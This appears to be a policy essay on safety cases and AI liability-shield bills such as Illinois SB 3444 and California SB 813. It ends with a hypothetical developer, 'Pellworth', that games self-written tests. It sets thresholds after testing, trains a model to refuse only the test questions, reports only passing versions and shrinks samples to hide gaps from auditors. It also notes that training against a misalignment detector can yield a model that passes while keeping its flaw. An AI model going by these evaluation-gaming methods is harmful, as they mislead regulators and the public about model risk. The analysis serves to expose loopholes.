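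One remedy, from *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), is to have people who write safety cases stop after each layer of the argument and look for ways it could be wrong before they continue. In the paper's example, they claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, then break this into claims about three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

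Suppose the engineers support the claim about low blood sugar with a test in which the pump never delivered an overdose. A hospital record of an overdose would be a *rebuttal*, because it is evidence that the claim is false. If the engineers had tested an older version of the software, that would be an *undercutting* challenge, because the test would no longer support the claim, though this would not show that the pump is dangerous. The safety case must address both kinds of challenge, and an independent reviewer then examines it.

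This would probably have helped with the Nimrod, where a search for contrary evidence would have turned up the leak records. But it still relies on people being willing to look. An author who wants approval can answer three weak objections and leave out the strong one. Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing danger instead of assuming safety, relies on the same willingness. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

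In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted the ministry to keep them, but to make them shorter, write them in-house and give the crews a major role. Yet old habits continued after the review. The Military Aviation Authority admits that, despite good intentions, safety cases for military aircraft have too often been collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting it.

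### The record since Piper Alpha

The best evidence for safety cases comes from the North Sea. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every operator prepare a safety case, and regulations requiring this followed in 1992. As the UK government (2005) explains in guidance on a later version of the rules, the operator submits the case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. It is a crime to run a platform without a case that the HSE has accepted.

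Acheampong and colleagues at Aberdeen University examined safety on British platforms from 1995 to 2011. They focused on oil and gas leaks, which are much more common than explosions and can cause them. Energy Voice reports that leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year, after adjusting for the platforms' age and type and other factors. That adds up to a fall of about 40% over 16 years.

The researchers attribute the fall to the safety case rules, but their data cannot firmly establish this. The data start after the rules came in, and the rules applied to all British platforms, so there is no earlier period or exempt group for comparison. Better equipment and the memory of Piper Alpha may account for some of the improvement. Platforms also remained dangerous. As the 30th anniversary of Piper Alpha approached, the HSE warned operators that they had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent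 years, according to JPT, an oil industry magazine. In 2012 the Elgin platform leaked for more than 50 days.

Wilkinson also cites a 2003 research review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the idea that the rules helped companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, no one had thought about the operation so systematically before writing the safety case. Views on whether the rules improved safety culture were mixed. Leveson has suggested that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under this kind of regulation, but Wilkinson points out that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support the claim.

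On balance, safety cases seem to have done some good offshore and none for the Nimrod. Chance and many other differences could explain this, but how the safety cases were reviewed is plausibly part of the reason. The HSE could refuse to let a platform operate, and it had its own experts to read the safety case. The Nimrod's reviewers had the power to object, but they did not read the aircraft's safety case.

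Even a regulator can focus too much on paperwork. Lord Cullen heard similar complaints about railways when he investigated a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

An experiment in India tested what happens when a reviewer has a reason to be honest. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the customer.

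Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop around.
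- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which is called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditing had largely become a formality. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the most important air pollutant, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that they chose numbers to fit it.

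Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Most of these auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution but had been paid not to measure it.

By the end of the trial, factories in the new system emitted about 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average than those in the old one. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

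Because the researchers assigned factories by lottery, this is stronger evidence than anything available on trading plans, harassment policies or safety cases, but it has limits. The trial introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It lasted only two years, and factories might have found ways to influence the new auditors over a longer period. It also depended on a regulator willing to punish at least the worst offenders. If the regulator had ignored the reports, honest auditing would have given factories little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

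More checking alone is not enough. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists describe a related experiment in Gujarat that roughly doubled official inspections at some factories, but average pollution barely changed. The regulator already used its own judgment to visit the factories it suspected most. The extra visits were assigned at random and rarely found violations serious enough to punish.

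### What these cases share with trading plans

In all four settings, the party that wanted credit controlled the record used to earn it. Insiders wrote their own trading plans, and employers wrote their own harassment policies. BAE assessed an aircraft that its predecessors had designed, and factories hired the people who measured their emissions. The official who gave the credit usually saw only the finished record. This arrangement is cheap and often sensible, because each party knows more than anyone else about its own affairs. But it makes the record least reliable when the truth is embarrassing.

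The motives differed. A dishonest executive needed to know the bad news to profit from a trading plan, and the auditors in Gujarat must often have known their figures were false. The people behind the Nimrod safety case mostly believed the aircraft was safe. An employer can likewise adopt a standard harassment policy in good faith and never find out that it doesn't work. Measures against dishonesty, such as the certification the SEC now requires from insiders, would do little about sincere complacency. Reviewers who look for problems could catch both dishonesty and complacency.

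How easily outsiders can check the result matters even more. An engineer can measure a factory's emissions in a day and compare them with the auditor's report. Outsiders can learn something about insiders' trades from share prices within months, but only as an average over many trades. Harassment often stays hidden because victims have good reasons not to report it. For a rare disaster, there may be nothing to measure until it happens. The Nimrod fleet flew for decades with the fault that destroyed XV230, and its safe record persuaded people not to look. A safety case for an AI system has the same problem if it concerns a catastrophe that has never occurred. A regulator could copy Gujarat's way of choosing and paying reviewers, but it would have no simple way to back-check that kind of claim.

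## Which AI laws and bills protect developers for following a procedure?

Several American bills have offered AI developers legal protection for following a procedure, but the two broadest did not become law in that form. Illinois SB 3444 stalled in committee in May 2026, and California legislators removed the protection from SB 813 before they passed it. Texas has a narrower defense against state enforcement, and the European Union lets companies rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require safety documents without granting immunity in return.

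### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It would have protected developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or $100 million of computing.

The shield covered only "critical harms", which had to involve death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result from the model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

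Oddly, the minimum can give a developer more protection when more people die. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network on its own and patients die when equipment fails. If 80 people die, their families can sue the developer for negligence, but if 120 die, the developer can use the shield against all 120 families.

To qualify, a developer had to meet three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
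2. It had published a "safety and security protocol" on its website, and it adhered to the protocol before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

The first condition still excused negligence. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that carelessly overlooked a danger could keep its protection. Drexel University law professor Anat Lior said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it does something highly dangerous, and expected intent to be very hard to prove in AI cases.

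The protocol was equivalent to a safety framework. It had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, which thresholds it used, what precautions it took and how it decided that a model needed more tests. It also had to cover security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and monitoring after release. The developer had to state whether it would use outside assessors, but it didn't have to use them. It also had to give examples of what it might do if a model crossed each threshold.

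The bill set no minimum standard for the tests or thresholds. It also did not require anyone to decide whether the model was safe enough, so a developer could qualify without a safety case.

The requirement to adhere to the protocol applied only "prior to the release" of the model. On a plain reading, a developer could promise to monitor a model after release, fail to do so and still qualify, unless a court found the failure reckless.

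In the transparency report, which was simpler, the developer had to name the model, summarize the results of its assessments and describe what it had done about any risks it found.

A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks between that model and one it had already evaluated in much the same way. This exemption would understandably spare a company from writing a new report after a minor correction. But the developer would make this judgment itself, without anyone's approval. After a disaster, a court could still ask whether the judgment had been reasonable.

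The bill also let developers redact both documents where necessary to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information". The last category could cover much of what an AI company knows about its models. Developers did not have to explain their redactions or give the state an unredacted copy.

Finally, the bill had three deemed-compliance clauses, which treated a developer as meeting its requirements because of commitments made elsewhere:

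- **European Union:** the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice.
- **Federal government:** the developer signed an agreement that let a federal agency study and evaluate its frontier models and publish information about those already on the market.
- **Another state:** the developer complied with a substantially similar safety framework in that state.

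The European and federal routes also required the developer to have "produced" a protocol similar to the one in the bill, but did not repeat the requirement to publish the protocol or adhere to it. The European route depended on agreeing to the rules, and the bill did not specify what would happen if the developer later broke them. The federal route did not require the agency to complete an evaluation or find the model safe. The developer still had to certify the agreement to the state attorney general, and a false certification would violate the Act, but the bill set no penalty.

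Another drafting problem was that these two routes satisfied all of "subsection (a)", including the condition about intentional and reckless harm. Read literally, the bill let a developer meet even that condition by signing an agreement. A court would probably reject this reading, but the bill should have ruled it out.

OpenAI had asked for similar treatment in California the year before. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, the company's chief global affairs officer raised the idea of letting international and federal frameworks count toward compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025).

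### OpenAI backs the Illinois bill, then rejects its shield

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, and the bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable for harm. OpenAI told WIRED that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

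Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI liability, told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, considered it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed SB 3444's liability shield, said 90% of the people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as the group described it, did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll probably overstates opposition to the bill. Still, it seems very unlikely that a majority supported it.

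In May 2026 OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help bring state rules into line with emerging national standards. Some people had taken the company's earlier silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement.

That explanation is not very convincing, because without the shield there would have been little left in SB 3444 to support. The bill made publishing a protocol a condition of protection and did not otherwise require it. But OpenAI, along with Anthropic, also endorsed SB 315, a competing bill that required outside audits and had no such shield.

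SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate extended the committee's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### California SB 813 loses its shield

California's SB 813 began with a stronger procedure and even broader protection for developers. Under the March 2025 version, written by state senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. These organizations would check whether developers had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as an affirmative defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

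The defense covered harm of any size and was not limited to the most powerful models. It also protected businesses that used a certified system and, unlike SB 3444, excused recklessness. But someone other than the developer had to approve the system, and the certificate had to be in force when the injury happened.

The most detailed criticism came from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for legislators that described the protection as near total immunity. In one example, a company buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer without proving intentional misconduct. The analysis warned that businesses would have a reason not to examine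 certified systems, because ignorance would help them show they intended no harm.

The committee also doubted that anyone would supervise the certifiers properly. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier, could not modify a certifier's plan, and would rely on each certifier's audit of its own independence. Certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards, and the only penalty they faced was losing their designation. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

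Another opponent, Consumer Attorneys of California, pointed out that courts can already consider compliance with good standards when deciding whether a company was careful. The defense would therefore matter most when the certifier's standards were inadequate. An opposing coalition that included Tech Equity noted that a developer would stay protected while the certifier was still withdrawing its certificate.

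Industry groups opposed the bill too, even though it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards organizations and worried that the new certifiers would exclude industry experts. Supporters, including a group of academics, believed independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

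In response, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care, but a plaintiff could rebut this with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. The presumption protected only developers, so businesses using the system would face ordinary liability again. The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers.

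This protection was much weaker than it might sound, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to present evidence of carelessness anyway. If that evidence was enough to overcome the presumption, a certificate would rarely have changed the outcome of a strong case. It might still have discouraged weaker cases or helped a developer persuade a jury.

The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill 10–0 in April 2025. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption could lead to more lawsuits and more complicated hearings. That committee held the bill in May, and it did not move again until January 2026.

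By then McNerney had rewritten the bill. The summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the January amendments removed the presumption. The certifiers became "independent verification organizations", and legislators spent the following months deciding which state body should supervise them. One version would have created a new AI standards commission, but the final version gave the job to the existing Government Operations Agency.

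The California Assembly passed SB 813 by a vote of 67–6 on August 30, the Senate agreed without a dissenting vote, and the governor approved it on September 9 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the agency must take steps to select and regulate organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Working groups will help identify standards, and designated organizations will report annually to the agency and the legislature.

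The official summary of the enacted law mentions no immunity, defense or presumption for developers. Without such protection, an assessment is only evidence in court, like any other safety document. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reports that McNerney presented the law as a response to federal inaction. The idea has also spread to Connecticut, where the General Assembly passed a voluntary pilot program for independent verification organizations, as Transformer reported in May.

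### The RISE Act and professional users

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Congress in June 2025. The bill covers a different situation from SB 3444. It would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. It would not apply when a patient asks a chatbot for medical advice directly.

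A developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product and keep them current:

- **Model card:** a technical description of the product's training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards.
- **Model specification:** the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden instructions and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training.

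The developer would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and ways the product can fail. The model card would have to follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of other companies. This sets a quality standard, which SB 3444 does not, but the standard depends on what competitors publish, so a thin model card may be enough if the whole industry writes thin ones.

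The redaction rules are also stricter. A developer could withhold parts of the model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

In return, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors. The definition of "error" includes misleading or incomplete output whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee, so the immunity would block many ordinary negligence claims. It would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and people could still sue under state law for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or harm from nonprofessional use.

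The most unusual feature is a duty to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material type of failure. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its dosing tool sometimes confuses pounds with kilograms, and it publishes no warning by March 31. If a doctor relying on the tool gives a child an overdose on April 10, the developer loses its immunity, provided that a timely warning would have prevented the injury. If the overdose happens on March 20, the developer is still immune unless it acted recklessly. It also keeps its immunity if the missing update had nothing to do with the harm.

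*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and argues that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. That is true, and injured clients could often sue the professional instead of the developer. But a doctor who used the tool carefully might not have been negligent, and the patient could then be left with nobody to sue.

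The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day Lummis introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

### Narrower protections in Texas, Colorado and Europe

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a defense tied to the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

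The Texas law gives a company a defense if it discovers its violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework. The defense also covers violations that a company finds by other means, such as testing or feedback. This is narrower than some summaries suggest, and it gives companies a reason to look for problems, at least if courts insist that the company made the discovery itself.

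The defense applies only to claims the state attorney general brings under the same Act, which mainly bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Someone injured by a careless developer would normally sue for negligence, and the defense does not apply to those suits.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If the attorney general sued a developer that had met the law's documentation and disclosure requirements, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

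After a delay, Colorado's law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes as a substantially narrowed version. The 2024 presumption is still a useful example of how to draft a modest legal protection, but it may no longer be the law in Colorado.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models can follow a code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Experts drafted the code with the European Commission's support, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Joining is voluntary, but companies that don't join must find another adequate way to show that they comply.

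The code's safety section applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. This report is closer to a safety case than anything SB 3444 required, and a regulator can challenge it.

The European code makes it easier for a company to satisfy the regulator, but it does not give the company immunity in Europe from claims for compensation. Illinois's SB 3444 would have let a company use its agreement to the code to help it escape liability for a disaster in the United States.

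### Required documents and audits without immunity

Three states have passed laws that require safety documents from the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template.

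Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares frontier AI legislation in California, New York and Illinois. All three states' rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports. Each must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

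These documents look much like the ones in SB 3444, but they have a different legal role. A developer that published nothing would have lost only its shield under SB 3444. The three state laws allow penalties of up to $1 million for failing to publish the required documents, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. If a developer publishes everything required and its model still hurts someone, the victim can bring the same negligence claim as before.

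The attorney general enforces the Illinois law, and private individuals cannot sue a developer for violating it. This does not make developers immune from other lawsuits. A victim could still sue a developer whose carelessness caused an injury, but not simply because the developer published its safety framework late.

SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring an annual outside audit from January 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give the auditor unredacted copies of its published documents, and it cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the results. It must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

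The developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor also checks only whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, so a developer whose framework sets dangerously high thresholds could pass.

Like SB 3444, SB 315 has a deemed-compliance clause. A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules, but only if a state agency has designated the federal standards as substantially equivalent. SB 3444 did not require that designation. Deemed compliance under SB 315 also affects only the developer's duties under the Act, whereas under SB 3444 it would have removed liability for a disaster.

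### Federal proposals in late 2026

The RISE Act remains the clearest federal proposal to shield developers from liability. Most prominent proposals in Congress since the RISE Act have dealt with new duties for developers, more liability, or states' power to regulate.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Overriding state law is not in itself a process-based safe harbor, because developers do not have to follow a procedure to benefit. The draft could still reduce developers' liability if its final wording covered negligence claims as well as AI statutes.

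House committees passed eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, senators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. It would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

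The negotiators had not published a text. The duty would also protect developers if passing a government test counted as conclusive proof that they had met it, but not if a court could still consider other evidence of carelessness.

Other legislators wanted to make lawsuits easier. In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Around the same time, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly in response to cyberattacks by AI agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). After winning both chambers in November, Democrats were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). A shield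 could still reappear in a compromise, perhaps in exchange for mandatory testing.

The table compares the main laws and bills as of December 2026.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do | Protection | Main exceptions or limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a transparency report, and adhere to the protocol before release; or use an exemption or deemed-compliance route | No liability for critical harms | Intentional or reckless harm | Never left committee; sent back to Assignments in May 2026 |
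| California SB 813, March 2025 | Hold a private certificate when the injury happens | Affirmative defense, also for businesses using the system | Intentional misconduct | Replaced by amendment |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | Hold a private certificate when the injury happens | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, for developers only | Contrary evidence accepted by the court | Removed in January 2026 |
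| California SB 813, final | Nothing to earn protection; the state will designate independent verifiers | None listed in the official summary | Not applicable | Enacted September 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish and update a model card and specification, and warn professionals of limitations | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, harm from late updates | Introduced June 2025; lapses in January 2027 if not passed |
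| Texas AI governance act | Find a violation through internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance or a similar framework | Defense against the attorney general's claims under the Act | Does not cover ordinary negligence claims | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Meet documentation and disclosure duties | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care against the attorney general | Contrary evidence | Narrower law signed May 2026 |
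| EU code of practice | Join and follow the code | A way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act | No immunity from compensation claims | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | None | Not applicable | In force since January 2026 (California); effective January 2027 (New York) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an annual outside audit | None against injury claims | Deemed compliance only with federal standards that the state has designated | Signed July 2026; effective January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

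## How could a developer earn the shield without making its system safer?

Suppose Illinois had passed SB 3444. An imaginary company, Pellworth, is about to release a model, P5, and some of its staff worry that P5 could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Pellworth wants the law's protection as cheaply as possible. It won't forge documents or set out to hurt anyone, but it will spend money on safety only where the law gives it a reason.

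Real companies have other motives, so Pellworth serves only to test the bill's wording. Still, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated companies behave rationally when they reduce their formal exposure to a rule instead of the harm they cause. SB 3444 would have had trouble stopping this because it lacked the good-faith condition that the trading-plan defense had from the start. The audit-based protections in *Frontier AI Auditing* also exclude certain bad-faith cases. With its paperwork in order, Pellworth would lose SB 3444's shield only for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly.

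### Writing rules that are easy to follow

Pellworth's easiest option is to write a protocol that requires very little. Under the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website, the protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of tests and thresholds. Pellworth could promise to ask P5 fifty questions about dangerous pathogens, set the threshold at 95% correct, and say that crossing it "may" lead to a meeting of senior managers. If P5 then scored 62%, Pellworth would have followed its protocol.

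This probably meets the bill's literal requirements, although a court might reject a protocol so empty that it did nothing to manage risk. The protocol restricts the developer very little, just as a trading plan with a single trade restricted the executive very little.

Even a demanding test can have little effect on safety if the developer knows exactly what is in it. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models a game between an evaluator and a developer that may know of important tasks the evaluator has never thought of. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by improving on those and neglecting the rest. The paper proves that no fixed, published set can guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter. Pellworth could game its test even more easily because it writes the test itself. It could train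 P5 to refuse those fifty questions but leave it willing to answer similar ones.

But a 95% threshold looks bad, so Pellworth might prefer one that looks strict. It tests P5 privately, gets a score of 62%, and publishes a protocol with a threshold of 65%. It repeats the test, gets about the same score, and reports that P5 stayed below the threshold.

An executive who learns bad news and then signs a trading plan is doing much the same thing. The executive breaks Rule 10b5-1, but Pellworth has probably not broken SB 3444, because the bill doesn't require a developer to write its protocol before testing. A threshold of 65% may also be defensible, so nobody can tell from the protocol how Pellworth arrived at it.

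Scientists call a similar practice p-hacking. A researcher who wants a particular result tries different ways of selecting and analyzing the data, then reports the one that produces it. The usual safeguard is preregistration, which means committing to the analysis in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that this safeguard fails in studies that use an existing language model, because the researcher can run the analysis first and commit to it afterward. Pellworth can do the same with P5, which it has months before anyone else.

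### Testing until something passes

Pellworth can also exploit the many legitimate choices in testing by running many tests and reporting the favorable ones. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model that scored 90% on a test for bias could score 99% without the answer options. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the gap came from the measurement, not from safer models. Gringras lists 29 such choices in the study's own analysis plan and says preregistration is almost nonexistent in AI safety testing.

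Pellworth can also pass the test by chance. Suppose P5 is dangerous, but the test is noisy and a dangerous model passes it 20% of the time. Pellworth trains five slightly different versions and tests each once. If the results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one passes and Pellworth can release it. With ten versions, the chance rises to 89%.

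To see how much this misleads a reader, suppose that a safe model passes 90% of the time, that P5 was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before any testing, and that all five versions share any underlying problem.

| What the reader knows | Chance that P5 is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Pellworth ran one test, and P5 passed | 18% |
| Pellworth tested five versions, and at least one passed | 40% |
| Pellworth tested five versions; one passed and four failed | 99.9% |

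If Pellworth reports only the pass, readers will assume the first row applies. The full results would make them almost certain that P5 is dangerous.

The 67% figure assumes that the test's errors are independent. If the errors have a cause that affects all five versions equally, the versions will all pass or all fail together, and the chance of a pass stays at 20%. In practice, the chance would probably be between 20% and 67%.

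Discarding models that fail is not always misleading. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an AI with the goals the developer intended. The developer trains a model using one idea, runs a test that is right 90% of the time, and moves to another idea if the model fails. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of having the intended goals, however many failed before it, because each new idea brought a new chance of success. But Pellworth's versions all share the same flaw, so more attempts only give the test more chances to pass a flawed model by mistake. A commenter on the post notes that real training ideas may also tend to succeed or fail together.

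According to the post, training a model directly to pass the test is much worse. The model may learn to pass without losing the flaw. Passing would then be almost no evidence of safety, and the chance that the model is safe would stay near 10%.

Pellworth can also make its tests less precise. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a safety figure to an auditor twelve times. When the company makes five estimates each time and reports the highest, it overstates the truth by about 4.5 points at a typical audit. When it cuts its sample from 1,000 cases to 100, an auditor who allows for ordinary sampling error has to tolerate a gap of about 10 points instead of 3, so an exaggeration of 5 points goes unnoticed. By the same formula, a test with fifty questions could hide a gap of almost 14 points.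 The simulation shows that these tricks can work but doesn't estimate how often companies use them.

Selective testing is like an executive's practice of adopting several trading plans and canceling the ones that turn out badly. Whether it breaks the letter of SB 3444 depends on how Pellworth writes its protocol. The transparency report must summarize assessments "conducted in accordance with" the protocol. If the protocol covers every version, leaving out four failures would violate this requirement. But if it requires only that the final version pass once, Pellworth can treat the earlier tests as ordinary development work and leave them out.

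The bill's ban on misleading statements covered only the certificate for a federal testing agreement, not the transparency report. Other fraud laws might still apply. The failed tests would remain in Pellworth's files, and an injured person's lawyer could use them as evidence of recklessness.

### Changing the commitment or the comparison

In January, Pellworth promises that outside experts will spend a month trying to get weapon instructions from P5 before release. In August, a competitor announces a similar model, and Pellworth replaces its protocol with one that requires only a week. It follows the new protocol and releases P5 in September.

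This is like canceling a trading plan after learning that the planned sale would be a mistake. But canceling ends the executive's defense for later sales, whereas Pellworth keeps its shield throughout. The bill does not specify how long a protocol must have been in force, and it does not restrict changes to the protocol, so Pellworth would violate the bill's wording only if it skipped the month without first changing the protocol.

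Some revisions are sensible, since a test can turn out to be useless. But Pellworth can keep the easy promises and revise those that would delay a release, so its promises give the public little protection when it matters most.

Pellworth might avoid producing any new documents by claiming that its next model is materially the same as P5 and so falls under the bill's exemption. The trading-plan rule is stricter, since a changed plan counts as a new one.

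Small differences can add up. Suppose P5 answers 20% of the hardest biology questions, and each later model answers 4 percentage points more than the last. Pellworth evaluates each model internally, compares it with the previous one, and calls the difference immaterial. After five releases, the score has doubled to 40% without a new public report. This might satisfy the exemption, which refers to an earlier evaluation but doesn't clearly require the developer to have published it. But Pellworth would have trouble convincing a court that its judgment was reasonable if it had advertised the new model as a breakthrough in biology.

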